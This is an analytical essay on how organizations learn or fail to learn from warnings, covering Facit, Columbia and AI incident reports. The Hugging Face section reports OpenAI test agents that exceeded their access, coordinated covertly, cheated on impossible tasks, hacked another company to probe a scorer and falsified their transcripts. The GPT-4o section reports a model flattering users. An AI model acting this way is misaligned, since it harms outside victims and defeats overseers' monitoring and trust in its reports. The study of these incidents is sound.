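Researchers who write case studies collect memos, minutes and interviews so they can trace a warning from the person who first raised it to the point where it stopped. Because this work is so detailed, they usually study only one or two organizations, often ones where something had gone badly wrong.

### A calculator maker surprised by electronics

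In 1970 Facit AB, a Swedish maker of office machines, employed 14,000 people, and its sales and profits had more than doubled since 1962. Its top managers considered mechanical calculators the key product. In the mid-1960s they had borrowed large sums to build plants that made better mechanical calculators, at lower cost, than any other company's in the world. Then customers turned to electronic calculators, and demand for mechanical ones fell steeply. After two years of losses, with bankruptcy near, the board sold Facit to a larger firm.

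The change took the top managers by surprise. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, reports that some engineers and lower-level managers were acutely aware of the electronic revolution, but their awareness never reached the top. A subsidiary had even designed electronic calculators and computers, which the top managers declined to put into production.

The subsidiary's engineers designed a product and saw the company carry on as before, which is a fairly pure case of audience learning. The engineers inside Facit are harder to classify because Starbuck does not say whether they tried to warn anyone. If they kept quiet because their job was to improve mechanical calculators, their learning was role-constrained.

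The top managers had evidence for their view. Facit routinely gathered information from its own customers, who liked mechanical calculators, so the managers concluded that these customers would be slow to switch. But it had no routine for gathering information from people who were buying electronic calculators. More data from the same customers would not have corrected the managers' mistake, just as studying more surviving firms would not have corrected the consultant's.

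They also fitted the new product into an old category. For years they had thought of their main difficulty as "competitive threat", meaning price competition between makers of similar machines. They treated electronic calculators as one more competitive threat and responded with their usual gradual, planned changes. Starbuck compares such a problem to a crystal, because people keep adding ideas that fit it and discarding those that don't.

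Even after failure, Facit's managers still believed that calculators were the product that mattered. They closed the factories that made typewriters and office furnishings to save the ones that made calculators. The managers who replaced them found that demand was at least three times what Facit could make for typewriters and at least twice for furnishings. Salespeople had been turning down orders. The company recovered in less than a year and added electronic products.

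The quick recovery after the sale suggests that Facit already had much of the knowledge it needed. But it is unclear how much of the recovery came from better-informed managers, since the larger owner may also have brought money.

Starbuck argues more broadly that organizations mostly act because of job assignments, budgets and calendars, then find problems to justify what they are doing. A factory, for example, starts work at a scheduled time whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. If he is right, much of an organization's activity does not start from anyone's belief about what works, and the learning cycle describes only a small part of what the organization does. He supports this with examples and other scholars' observations rather than a count, and several of his lessons come from organizations in crisis, where unreflective habits had probably done unusual harm.

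Starbuck, Barnett and Baumard (2008) argue in *Payoffs and pitfalls of strategic learning* that learning from success helps a firm briefly but eventually makes it less able to survive, while rationalization and defensive behavior keep it from learning from failure. Facit's history fits both claims, but they are too pessimistic as a general rule, because airlines whose past errors had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents.

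### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide (NASA, 2011) broke off its external fuel tank. The foam hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) began by asking why NASA had kept flying for years with known foam problems, and why managers had decided that the foam strike on Columbia was no threat to the mission despite their engineers' concerns. The first question points to superstitious learning, and the second to audience learning.

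Soon after confirming that foam had struck Columbia, a group of photo analysts e-mailed a report and video clips throughout NASA and its contractors. Engineers worried that the foam had damaged the wing and wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. One manager, who held a top-secret clearance and knew the procedure for requesting such pictures, agreed to look into it. NASA never obtained the pictures, although the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests from NASA engineers or managers and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

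The people who asked for the pictures had acted on their suspicion, so their learning was not role-constrained, but the organization's action stayed the same. Any engineer who was worried but thought the request was someone else's job would have been role-constrained, and would have left less trace in the records.

The engineers were in a weaker position than the engineer in the chatbot flattery case, who had a test result to send to the release group. They had only a suspicion and were asking for pictures to check it. Managers could truthfully say that nobody had shown them a damaged wing, but this was partly because they had not obtained the pictures.

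The board wrote that the engineers' concerns "were competing with – and were defeated by" management's belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Its account does not suggest that managers had a good reason to refuse. Managers also could not count on the safety staff to question their belief about foam. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of its report, the board found that the shuttle program's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment.

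The belief that foam was harmless developed over earlier flights, when shuttles lost foam in violation of their design requirements and still landed safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how managers came to define these losses as acceptable and to treat foam as a maintenance issue between flights instead of a danger during them. Months before Columbia's last flight, another shuttle mission, STS-112, had a significant strike by foam from the same area of the tank, and NASA continued flying.

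Each safe landing after a foam strike was a near miss that managers could count as a success. Like a few months without an outage at the payments company, it was weak evidence of safety, because the damage depended on the foam's size and speed and where it hit.

This fits the 1988 sense of superstitious learning better than the 1975 sense. Managers found the safe landings compelling and drew the wrong conclusion from them about the damage foam could do. But they could make that mistake without believing that the decision to keep flying had made the shuttles land safely.

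According to the board, the deadline for completing Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, also encouraged managers to keep flying after the strike on STS-112. A manager might therefore have approved the next flight while still thinking foam was dangerous. The deadline and the belief that foam was not dangerous both favored flying, so the decision alone does not show how much each contributed.

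The two breaks reinforced each other. Managers who thought foam was harmless saw little reason to get pictures, and without pictures, they had nothing to contradict that belief while the shuttle was still in orbit. As with the hot stove effect, the belief discouraged people from gathering the information that could correct it.

Sally Ride, a member of the board, had also served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and she saw "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. That commission had started with two questions very similar to the board's. If NASA had learned about the part that failed in 1986 but not about the danger of flying with known faults, its learning was situational in Kim's sense.

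### Pressure that seems to work

Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from an action that temporarily improves results. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) studied a division of an American carmaker that designed and made electronic components. They interviewed 56 people about two improvement programs, one in the division's factories and one in product development.

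Before the factory program, managers reviewed output per worker every day, and supervisors knew they would be in trouble if they missed a target. One staff member recalled that when a line was producing 20 percent scrap, supervisors who were told to stop it and fix the problem would say they couldn't reach their numbers that way. Their learning was role-constrained, since they could see that the line needed repair but had to meet their targets.

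The loop begins when output falls short of what managers want. They have to decide whether the fault lies in the process, such as a worn tool, or in the workers. The workers are the more obvious suspects because their effort is visible, comes just before the output, and rises and falls with it. A worn tool may cause trouble much later and in another part of the factory. Psychologists have also found that people tend to explain behavior by character rather than circumstances. Managers therefore conclude that the workers are not trying hard enough and pressure them.

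Workers who are already busy can produce more only by giving up something else, so they cut back on maintenance, training and experiments. Managers can't easily see these cuts, and workers have reason to hide them. Output rises, and managers take the rise as proof that the workers had been slacking.

In a hypothetical example, a production crew works ten hours a day, running its line for eight and maintaining it for two. The line makes 100 parts an hour, of which 10 percent are defective, so the crew produces 720 good parts a day. Two hours of maintenance a day is just enough to keep wear from raising the defect rate, which would otherwise climb by 5 percentage points a month. The manager wants 800 good parts a day and threatens penalties, so the crew stops doing maintenance.

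| Period | Hours running the line | Defective parts | Good parts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pressure | 8 | 10% | 720 |
| Month 1 | 10 | 10% | 900 |
| Month 2 | 10 | 15% | 850 |
| Month 3 | 10 | 20% | 800 |
| Month 4 | 10 | 25% | 750 |
| Month 5 | 10 | 30% | 700 |

The line meets the target for three months. When it misses in the fourth, the manager remembers that pressure worked last time and applies more. The line misses because the crew has skipped maintenance since the first month, but by then so much else may have changed that the connection is hard to see.

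Getting out of the trap looks like a mistake at first because output falls. If the crew went back to two hours of maintenance a day in the fifth month, defects would stay at 30 percent and output would fall to 560. Cutting defects by 5 points a month would take four hours a day, and output would start at 420. A manager who tried this for a month would probably conclude that maintenance programs don't work.

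Repenning and Sterman connect the loop to superstitious learning as Levitt and March describe it. The 1975 definition would exclude the loop, because the pressure does raise output. A comparison group could also mislead the manager. If he put pressure on a randomly chosen half of his lines, they would average 800 good parts a day over five months, and the others 720. To avoid being misled, he would have to notice the downward trend or keep the trial going much longer.

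When pressure stops producing results, managers may turn to closer monitoring, and workers find ways around it. Supervisors in the division's factories secretly stockpiled unfinished parts to keep their machines running and look efficient. In product development, engineers called the weekly review the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. When managers discovered such tricks, they had real evidence that their staff were untrustworthy, because acting on that false belief had made it partly true.

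The factory program escaped this loop. Its leader had found that one product spent 18 days in the plant, but workers added value to it for only about two hours, or 0.5 percent of that time. Between 1988 and 1995, the division cut its average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one. It saved hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because it no longer needed two of the five new factories it had planned.

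The same executive then led the product development program, which failed to achieve most of its goals. Engineers were supposed to document reusable designs and learn new software while meeting their usual deadlines. Some did not have computers powerful enough to run the software. The engineers said they lacked time, while senior managers blamed a lack of discipline, which the manager in charge of the program attributed to Western culture.

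People disagreed about how badly the program had done. The executive rated it a 50 percent success. The manager in charge thought it had met 80 to 90 percent of its goals for new tools but less than 20 percent of those for documentation and project management. None of the engineers Repenning and Sterman interviewed thought it had materially changed their jobs.

Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results to delay. Manufacturing a product never took more than a month, so the factories saw gains within months, and little else changed in the meantime. Development projects took more than three years, during which technology, staff and competitors all changed. The explanation is plausible, and because one executive led both programs, a difference in leadership is unlikely to account for the contrast. But the explanation was developed from these two programs, so they cannot also test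 it. Researchers could test it at other companies by checking Repenning and Sterman's prediction that the trap will be more common where improvements take longer to pay off, more changes in the meantime and people have less spare time.

Repenning and Sterman have the least evidence about what the factory managers believed before the program. The managers said little about it, so Repenning and Sterman relied heavily on the targets and penalties the managers had used. Their support for the step in which rising output convinces a manager comes mostly from psychological research and a few stories. In one story, a project manager had to phone his boss every hour until the project team solved a problem. The team was already working around the clock, but the boss supposedly credited his own intervention. The story comes from the project manager, who may have misjudged what his boss thought.

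### Learning from an event that happens once

A factory manager can look at another month's figures, but an organization that has just had its first serious accident has only one case to learn from and hopes to avoid a second. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two strategies for learning from rare events.

One way to learn more from an event is to record more of what happened, ask for several interpretations, and judge the result against more than one goal. After the foam strike on STS-112, for example, NASA could have asked how close the foam had come to a vulnerable part of the shuttle, as well as whether the crew had returned safely. The pictures that engineers wanted of Columbia in flight would also have given NASA more to learn from, even if they had shown an undamaged wing.

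The other strategy is to learn from near misses or imagined events. An investigator might treat STS-112 as an accident that luck prevented, and ask what would have happened if the foam had struck a few feet to one side. She could then simulate 1,000 strikes with different sizes, speeds and points of impact and count how many broke the wing, which would give her many cases to study from one flight.

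Imagined histories can be wrong because they depend on the beliefs of the person imagining them. If a simulation assumes that foam cannot break a wing panel, it will show no breaks in 1,000 strikes. If it assumes that foam above a certain speed always breaks a panel, it might show 50. Neither result is evidence about how foam behaves, though both may look more convincing than a manager's opinion. Physical tests can provide better evidence, and investigators fired foam at wing panels after the Columbia accident.

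Collecting several interpretations also makes it harder for an organization to reach enough agreement to act. March and colleagues recognize this tension and do not claim that their methods guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

They also discuss why some events become critical incidents that organizations keep returning to. An event may come at a turning point in history, change what people believe, or serve as a powerful metaphor. None of these makes the event typical, which is a problem for researchers as well as organizations.

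### Hindsight and famous disasters

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified eight missed opportunities after it knew how the flight had ended. While Columbia was in orbit, each was one decision among many, and NASA's managers could not have known which would matter.

Studying only disasters can distort judgments of the managers involved. Suppose a space program flies 100 missions. Managers leave a serious warning unanswered on 30 of them, and two of those 30 end in disaster. The other 70 flights land safely. A researcher who studies only the disasters finds an ignored warning both times and may conclude that ignoring a warning usually ends badly, even though 28 of the 30 flights with ignored warnings landed safely. The warnings were still useful, because both disasters followed one. But a fair assessment of the managers has to include the 28 safe flights, which researchers rarely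 write case studies about.

Facit's story has the same weakness. Some companies have surely had engineers who were certain about a technology that never caught on, and managers who were right to ignore them. Researchers have little reason to study these companies, because they just go on selling their old products.

This objection is weaker in the case of Columbia. The engineers asked NASA for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was still in orbit, so the record of their concern does not depend on anyone's memory after the crash. A modest chance of serious damage would have been reason enough to take the pictures. Managers can therefore be criticized for not getting them without assuming that they should have foreseen the disaster.

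The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's wider conclusion, that management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam, is harder to check. The board thought the accident was unlikely to be a random event. It acknowledged that it was influenced by members of Congress, who had suggested that it examine human spaceflight broadly and not just look for the physical fault. The board may well have been right about the management practices, but one accident is not enough to tell how often those practices would lead to disaster, and NASA had already flown for years with known foam problems.

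To guard against hindsight, Repenning and Sterman compared interviewees' accounts with archived data and observed the work themselves. They also let every interviewee read the whole written case, and accepted changes only where further data could settle a factual dispute. These checks worked better for the factories, which had kept records of production times and quality, than for product development, which had few figures to compare with people's memories.

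They deliberately chose one program that had been a dramatic success and one that had been a dramatic failure. This helped because a feature present in both could not by itself explain the failure. But the choice leaves out programs with middling results, which may be the most common kind.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* notes that a group of qualitative studies treats learning from failure as the exception, while statistical studies find large effects. It attributes part of the difference to a faulty method in the statistical studies, which makes learning look more common than it is. The choice of cases may also contribute by making learning look rarer than it is, because a company that ignores a warning and collapses makes a more memorable story than one that quietly corrects a fault.

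A researcher could reduce this bias by choosing the warnings before anyone knows how they turn out. She might take every safety concern that a company's engineers recorded in one year, find out who received each one and what they did about it, and follow them all for several years, including any that prove to be false alarms.

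## What AI developers' incident reports show

AI developers' incident reports start with a failure that has already happened and that outsiders have often noticed. Although the company is writing about itself, its report can show who first saw a problem and what they did about it, which outsiders would struggle to find out any other way. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have described three incidents in enough detail to follow them through the learning cycle.

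### A flattering update to ChatGPT

The chatbot company with the flattery problem was a made-up example, but OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, thought this one "felt" slightly off before its release. They didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

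The model generally did well on OpenAI's test questions, including those about behavior. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users to see how they react, people seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease and launched the update.

By Sunday, after two days of watching how people used the new model, OpenAI had changed its mind. That night it revised the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

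The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on the day OpenAI published its account that the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' judgment (Willison, 2025). On his reading, this was audience learning, because the testers noticed something and spoke up but the company released the model anyway. OpenAI also called the launch "the wrong call".

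But the people who approved the release knew the testers were uneasy, though the testers had not identified what was wrong, and weighed that unease against evidence from users. This suggests that the link between individual and organization was working and that OpenAI misinterpreted its evidence. It counted users' approval as a sign of success, although users may approve of a model because it flatters them. This second reading seems better, because a larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

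The same account contains a clearer example of knowledge that wasn't acted on. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. None of this work had become part of the release process. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these researchers had asked for a release test. This was audience learning if they had, and role-constrained learning if they thought releases were outside their role.

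### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy changed within days. On April 29 it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). On May 2 it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI now believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

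Testing each change separately can easily miss this kind of problem. Suppose the main reward signal favors a candid answer by 3 points. Adding a signal based on user ratings shifts the score 2 points toward the flattering answer, and a change to memory shifts it 1.5 points the same way. The candid answer still wins with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by half a point when both are made.

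OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". This caution was justified because restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, which could show that the update was to blame but not which part of it. OpenAI could have trained versions that each left out one change, but it did not report doing so. It also said that memory seemed to make flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

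OpenAI's remedies did not depend much on which change was to blame. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, promised better training techniques and more ways for users to give feedback. In the May account, OpenAI added evaluations of flattery to the release process and said it would block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight.

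OpenAI had good reason to add the new evaluations, since it had been releasing models without measuring a fault it already knew about. The lesson about testers is less certain because it comes from one launch that went wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well, so it is unclear how many good updates the new policy would delay.

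### Three faults at once at Anthropic

Users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were the first to notice that its answers had become worse, and they began to complain in early August 2025. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults that overlapped in time, all in the systems that run Claude rather than in how Anthropic had trained its models.

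| Fault | Began | Effect | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix from September 4 |
| A wrong setting corrupted some answers | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in computer code | Reversed on September 2 |
| New code exposed a fault in a program that prepares software for Google's chips | August 25–26 | Claude sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word | Reversed on September 4 for one model and September 12 for another |

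The first fault was hard to see because it initially affected only 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose that 2 percent of normal answers and 20 percent of faulty ones lead to a complaint. If 0.8 percent of answers are faulty, the complaint rate rises from 2 to 2.1 percent, which could easily be chance. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. At that level, the complaint rate in this example would be 4.9 percent.

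The complaints did not point to one cause because each fault had different symptoms and affected different models and hardware. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to its servers.

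Superstitious learning could easily have happened here. On September 2, Anthropic reversed the setting that corrupted answers. If complaints had then eased for some other reason, its engineers might have declared the problem solved with two faults still in place. The engineers kept looking after the reversal. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices from Anthropic, reported on September 12 that the second problem the company had identified also affected another model, Opus 3. User reports had helped the company discover this.

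The engineers also tested their explanation of the third fault directly by writing a short program that reproduced the wrong result on Google's chips and gave the right one on ordinary processors. A bank's managers cannot rerun a merger to test their explanation of what went wrong.

The same fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they thought they had found the root cause, so they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. For eight months, Anthropic had what Kim calls know-how without know-why. This also fits the 1988 sense of superstitious learning fairly well, because the workaround had a real effect but the engineers were wrong about what it did.

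In the end, though, the company completed the learning cycle. Users noticed a problem, engineers looked for the causes, and the company reversed or fixed the ones they found. It then changed its routines by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also switched to a more exact method of choosing words, which slowed Claude down less than it once had.

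A critic could say that Anthropic completed the learning cycle slowly, since a month passed between the first fault and its fix. Anthropic also suspected that the third fault had affected Sonnet 4 as well, but could not reproduce the effect. Reversing the change there anyway was sensible, but it meant that Anthropic never learned whether that part of its diagnosis was right. It published no complaint rates from before and after the repairs, so readers have to take its word that the answers recovered.

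### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the third incident, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public.

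OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's longer technical report.

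On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed its evaluations. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and made the connection the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that it had already canceled them.

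The May warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July crash. The kind of break in the learning cycle depends on what the team that saw the message board did next, which OpenAI's blog post doesn't explain. If the team told someone with the power to stop the training and nothing happened, this was audience learning. If its members thought reporting it was somebody else's job, it was role-constrained learning. If they kept the observation within their team, Kim would call it fragmented learning.

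On June 27, the alert reached people who could respond, and they investigated it but misjudged what it meant. In July, the security team fixed a security fault without realizing that the agents' cooperation was itself a problem. OpenAI says its staff did not yet understand the wider implications. Both decisions look like learning under ambiguity. The July repair may also have made the problem harder to recognize, because it erased the message board, the problem's most visible sign.

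The warnings came before the harm, as the engineers' requests did before the loss of Columbia. But to judge the June 27 decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had dealt with that summer and how many had mattered.

### Why the agents did it

At first, people thought the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for these answers in Hugging Face's data.

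On August 26, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a different account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete without cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

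OpenAI published its own explanation the same day. It called the search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but also said that most of the agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they thought they needed more. OpenAI's actual scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts and could both be right about different stages. The agents may have begun by looking for answers and then turned to the scorer once they had them. But the difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already knew them.

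Impossible tasks play an important role in both accounts. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. These tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with unsolved tasks may have kept working for longer and so had more time to find the board, but this would also be a reason to let them give up.

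The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI reported that agents in one training run had increasingly probed the systems around them and that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. It said this "may have contributed" to their later behavior. It also suspected that agents had learned to communicate without permission because it had trained them to cooperate on other tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but a habit that grows during training could have several causes. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training, so OpenAI's account is the only one on this point.

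OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. It calculated that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behavior. If the current system includes those improvements, it relies on knowledge that no system could have had in July.

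### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies covered nearly every suspected cause. The company isolated the agents' test environments more strictly and required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. It also began expanding training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, and developing training that teaches them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

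It also wrote clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or let it restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On June 27 the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt about a sufficiently severe alert would be a reason to stop. This remedy most directly addresses the company's failure to act on the warnings.

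A company that makes all these changes at once won't know which of them works, but nobody would want it to leave known weaknesses open for the sake of a cleaner comparison. It can study each change separately in controlled tests later.

OpenAI also paused part of the training of models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. Axios reported that it was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra. The company clearly acted on what it had learned, and it said that doing so significantly set back its research.

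This is good evidence that OpenAI can act on a warning it takes seriously. It is weaker evidence that staff warnings now influence its decisions, because the pause followed a publicly known breach, whereas the May warning was known only inside the company. OpenAI also cited Astra's abilities as a separate reason for stronger safeguards, so the breach may not explain the whole delay.

### How companies usually respond

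Few companies explain their failures in this much detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The database's founders took inspiration from aviation, where companies learn from investigators' reports on each other's accidents. In March 2025, the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, nearly all from the news media.

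Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from a company responsible for the AI system. Richards and colleagues found that 97 percent of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, did not meet the editors' own definition. Many of these reports recorded reactions from victims, lawmakers or other people who had not built or used the system. In others, a spokesperson answered a journalist's question, often by blaming a customer or supplier.

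Only five reports were official responses that the company had volunteered. One concerned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The companies said they intended to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found that the companies "communicated nothing about what was being learnt" or what they would do differently.

The companies may still have learned from these incidents without saying so publicly. Microsoft, for example, could have rewritten its whole testing procedure without telling a newspaper. The database also depends on English-language media, which favor surprising and controversial incidents, and on a few people who submit most of the reports. Richards and colleagues therefore avoid claims about AI incidents in general. Their results still show how little one company can learn from another's public statements. An engineer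 elsewhere who wanted to avoid Tay's mistakes would have had to guess what Microsoft now did differently.

They also found tentative signs that organizations get fuller responses than individual users when an AI system harms them. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay, but it launched a formal investigation within a month of another incident, which harmed an organization. OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern. The flattering update affected ordinary users and led to blog posts, while the attack on another company led to a long technical report and an outside investigation. But the attack was also much more serious, which alone may explain the fuller response.

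### Are AI companies drifting towards disaster?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are repeating the history of organizations that suffered famous disasters. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happened at NASA before the loss of Challenger. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetition they come to see the practice as normal, even if nobody is reckless or dishonest.

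Barkett and colleagues study Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identify four mechanisms. One is pressure to produce, which gradually forces people who urge caution to prove that going ahead is dangerous. Another is false assurance from past success, as when each safe flight made the next easier to approve. A third, which they call structural secrecy, occurs when an organization's division into departments and ranks keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Finally, independent oversight weakens as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

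Two of these mechanisms resemble breaks in the learning cycle. False assurance is close to superstitious learning in the 1988 sense, and structural secrecy can lead to audience learning or fragmented learning.

The Hugging Face incident supports the argument about secrecy fairly well, because the people who handled the July crash did not know what another team had seen in May. It offers less support for normalization, which would require people at OpenAI to know about the message board and gradually stop worrying about it. Many of the relevant people seem not to have known. The staff on call on June 27 did know, but their single decision does not show a gradual change. NASA had flown with foam losses for years, while the agents' message board was about two months old when the attack began.

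OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports don't show how much production pressure mattered. OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a competitor when it explained why it launched the flattering update. The company may not have faced such pressure, or it may have preferred not to discuss it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people often regard disasters as freak accidents, although someone usually knew of the danger beforehand and the organization did not act. They also warn that an accident can happen when every part of a system works as designed. The flattering update fits this description well, since each change had passed its own test. They think AI developers concentrate too much on technical fixes. That fairly describes much of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, though not its new rules for reporting concerns and stopping work.

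Both papers rely mainly on analogy and draw their lessons from disasters. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. Evidence of drift would require tracking whether AI companies tolerate more warnings of the same kind over several years.

### What companies may leave out

In all three incidents, people outside the company had seen the effects before it published its explanation. Companies are less likely to report publicly on problems that stay internal, whether they ignored those problems or dealt with them well, so public reports cannot show which response is more common.

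There are more incidents than long reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR used private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to describe 44 cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions by their own models. The timing suggests that companies look harder for such incidents, or are more willing to admit them, after a competitor discloses one.

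A company also writes with other readers in mind. In the two days before OpenAI published its account, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it over the attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. In the technical report, as Axios quotes it, OpenAI said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted that it had failed to do something it ought to have done, and not just that it might have responded sooner. Lawyers would certainly notice the difference, though there is no evidence that they chose either wording.

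The company also chooses which events to present. The timeline in OpenAI's blog post lists 16 events, most of them actions by the agents. It omits the June 27 alert, when people at OpenAI had a chance to stop the evaluation. The technical report includes their decision, so OpenAI did not hide it. But someone who read only the blog post would learn much more about the agents' mistakes than about the staff's.

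### What outside investigators can add

Wijk and colleagues corrected the first explanation of why the agents attacked and also pressed for better data. OpenAI invited them for two days, then brought them back twice because the data they had received was incomplete. They began with about 285 records of agents' work and ended with about 1,300, which covered more than 90 percent of the agents' known activity on the message board during the main week. They write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding.

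The investigators had to consider whether the agents had altered the records of their own actions, a problem that air-crash investigators seldom have with flight recorders. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skillful forgeries.

Most of the transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators checked what they could, but admit that they had to rely on it heavily and could not rule out that it had deceived them.

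The terms of their work were a more serious limit. On July 28, METR published a list of the questions outside investigators should answer after such an incident and the access they might need. The agreement with OpenAI, reached the next day, covered only part of that list.

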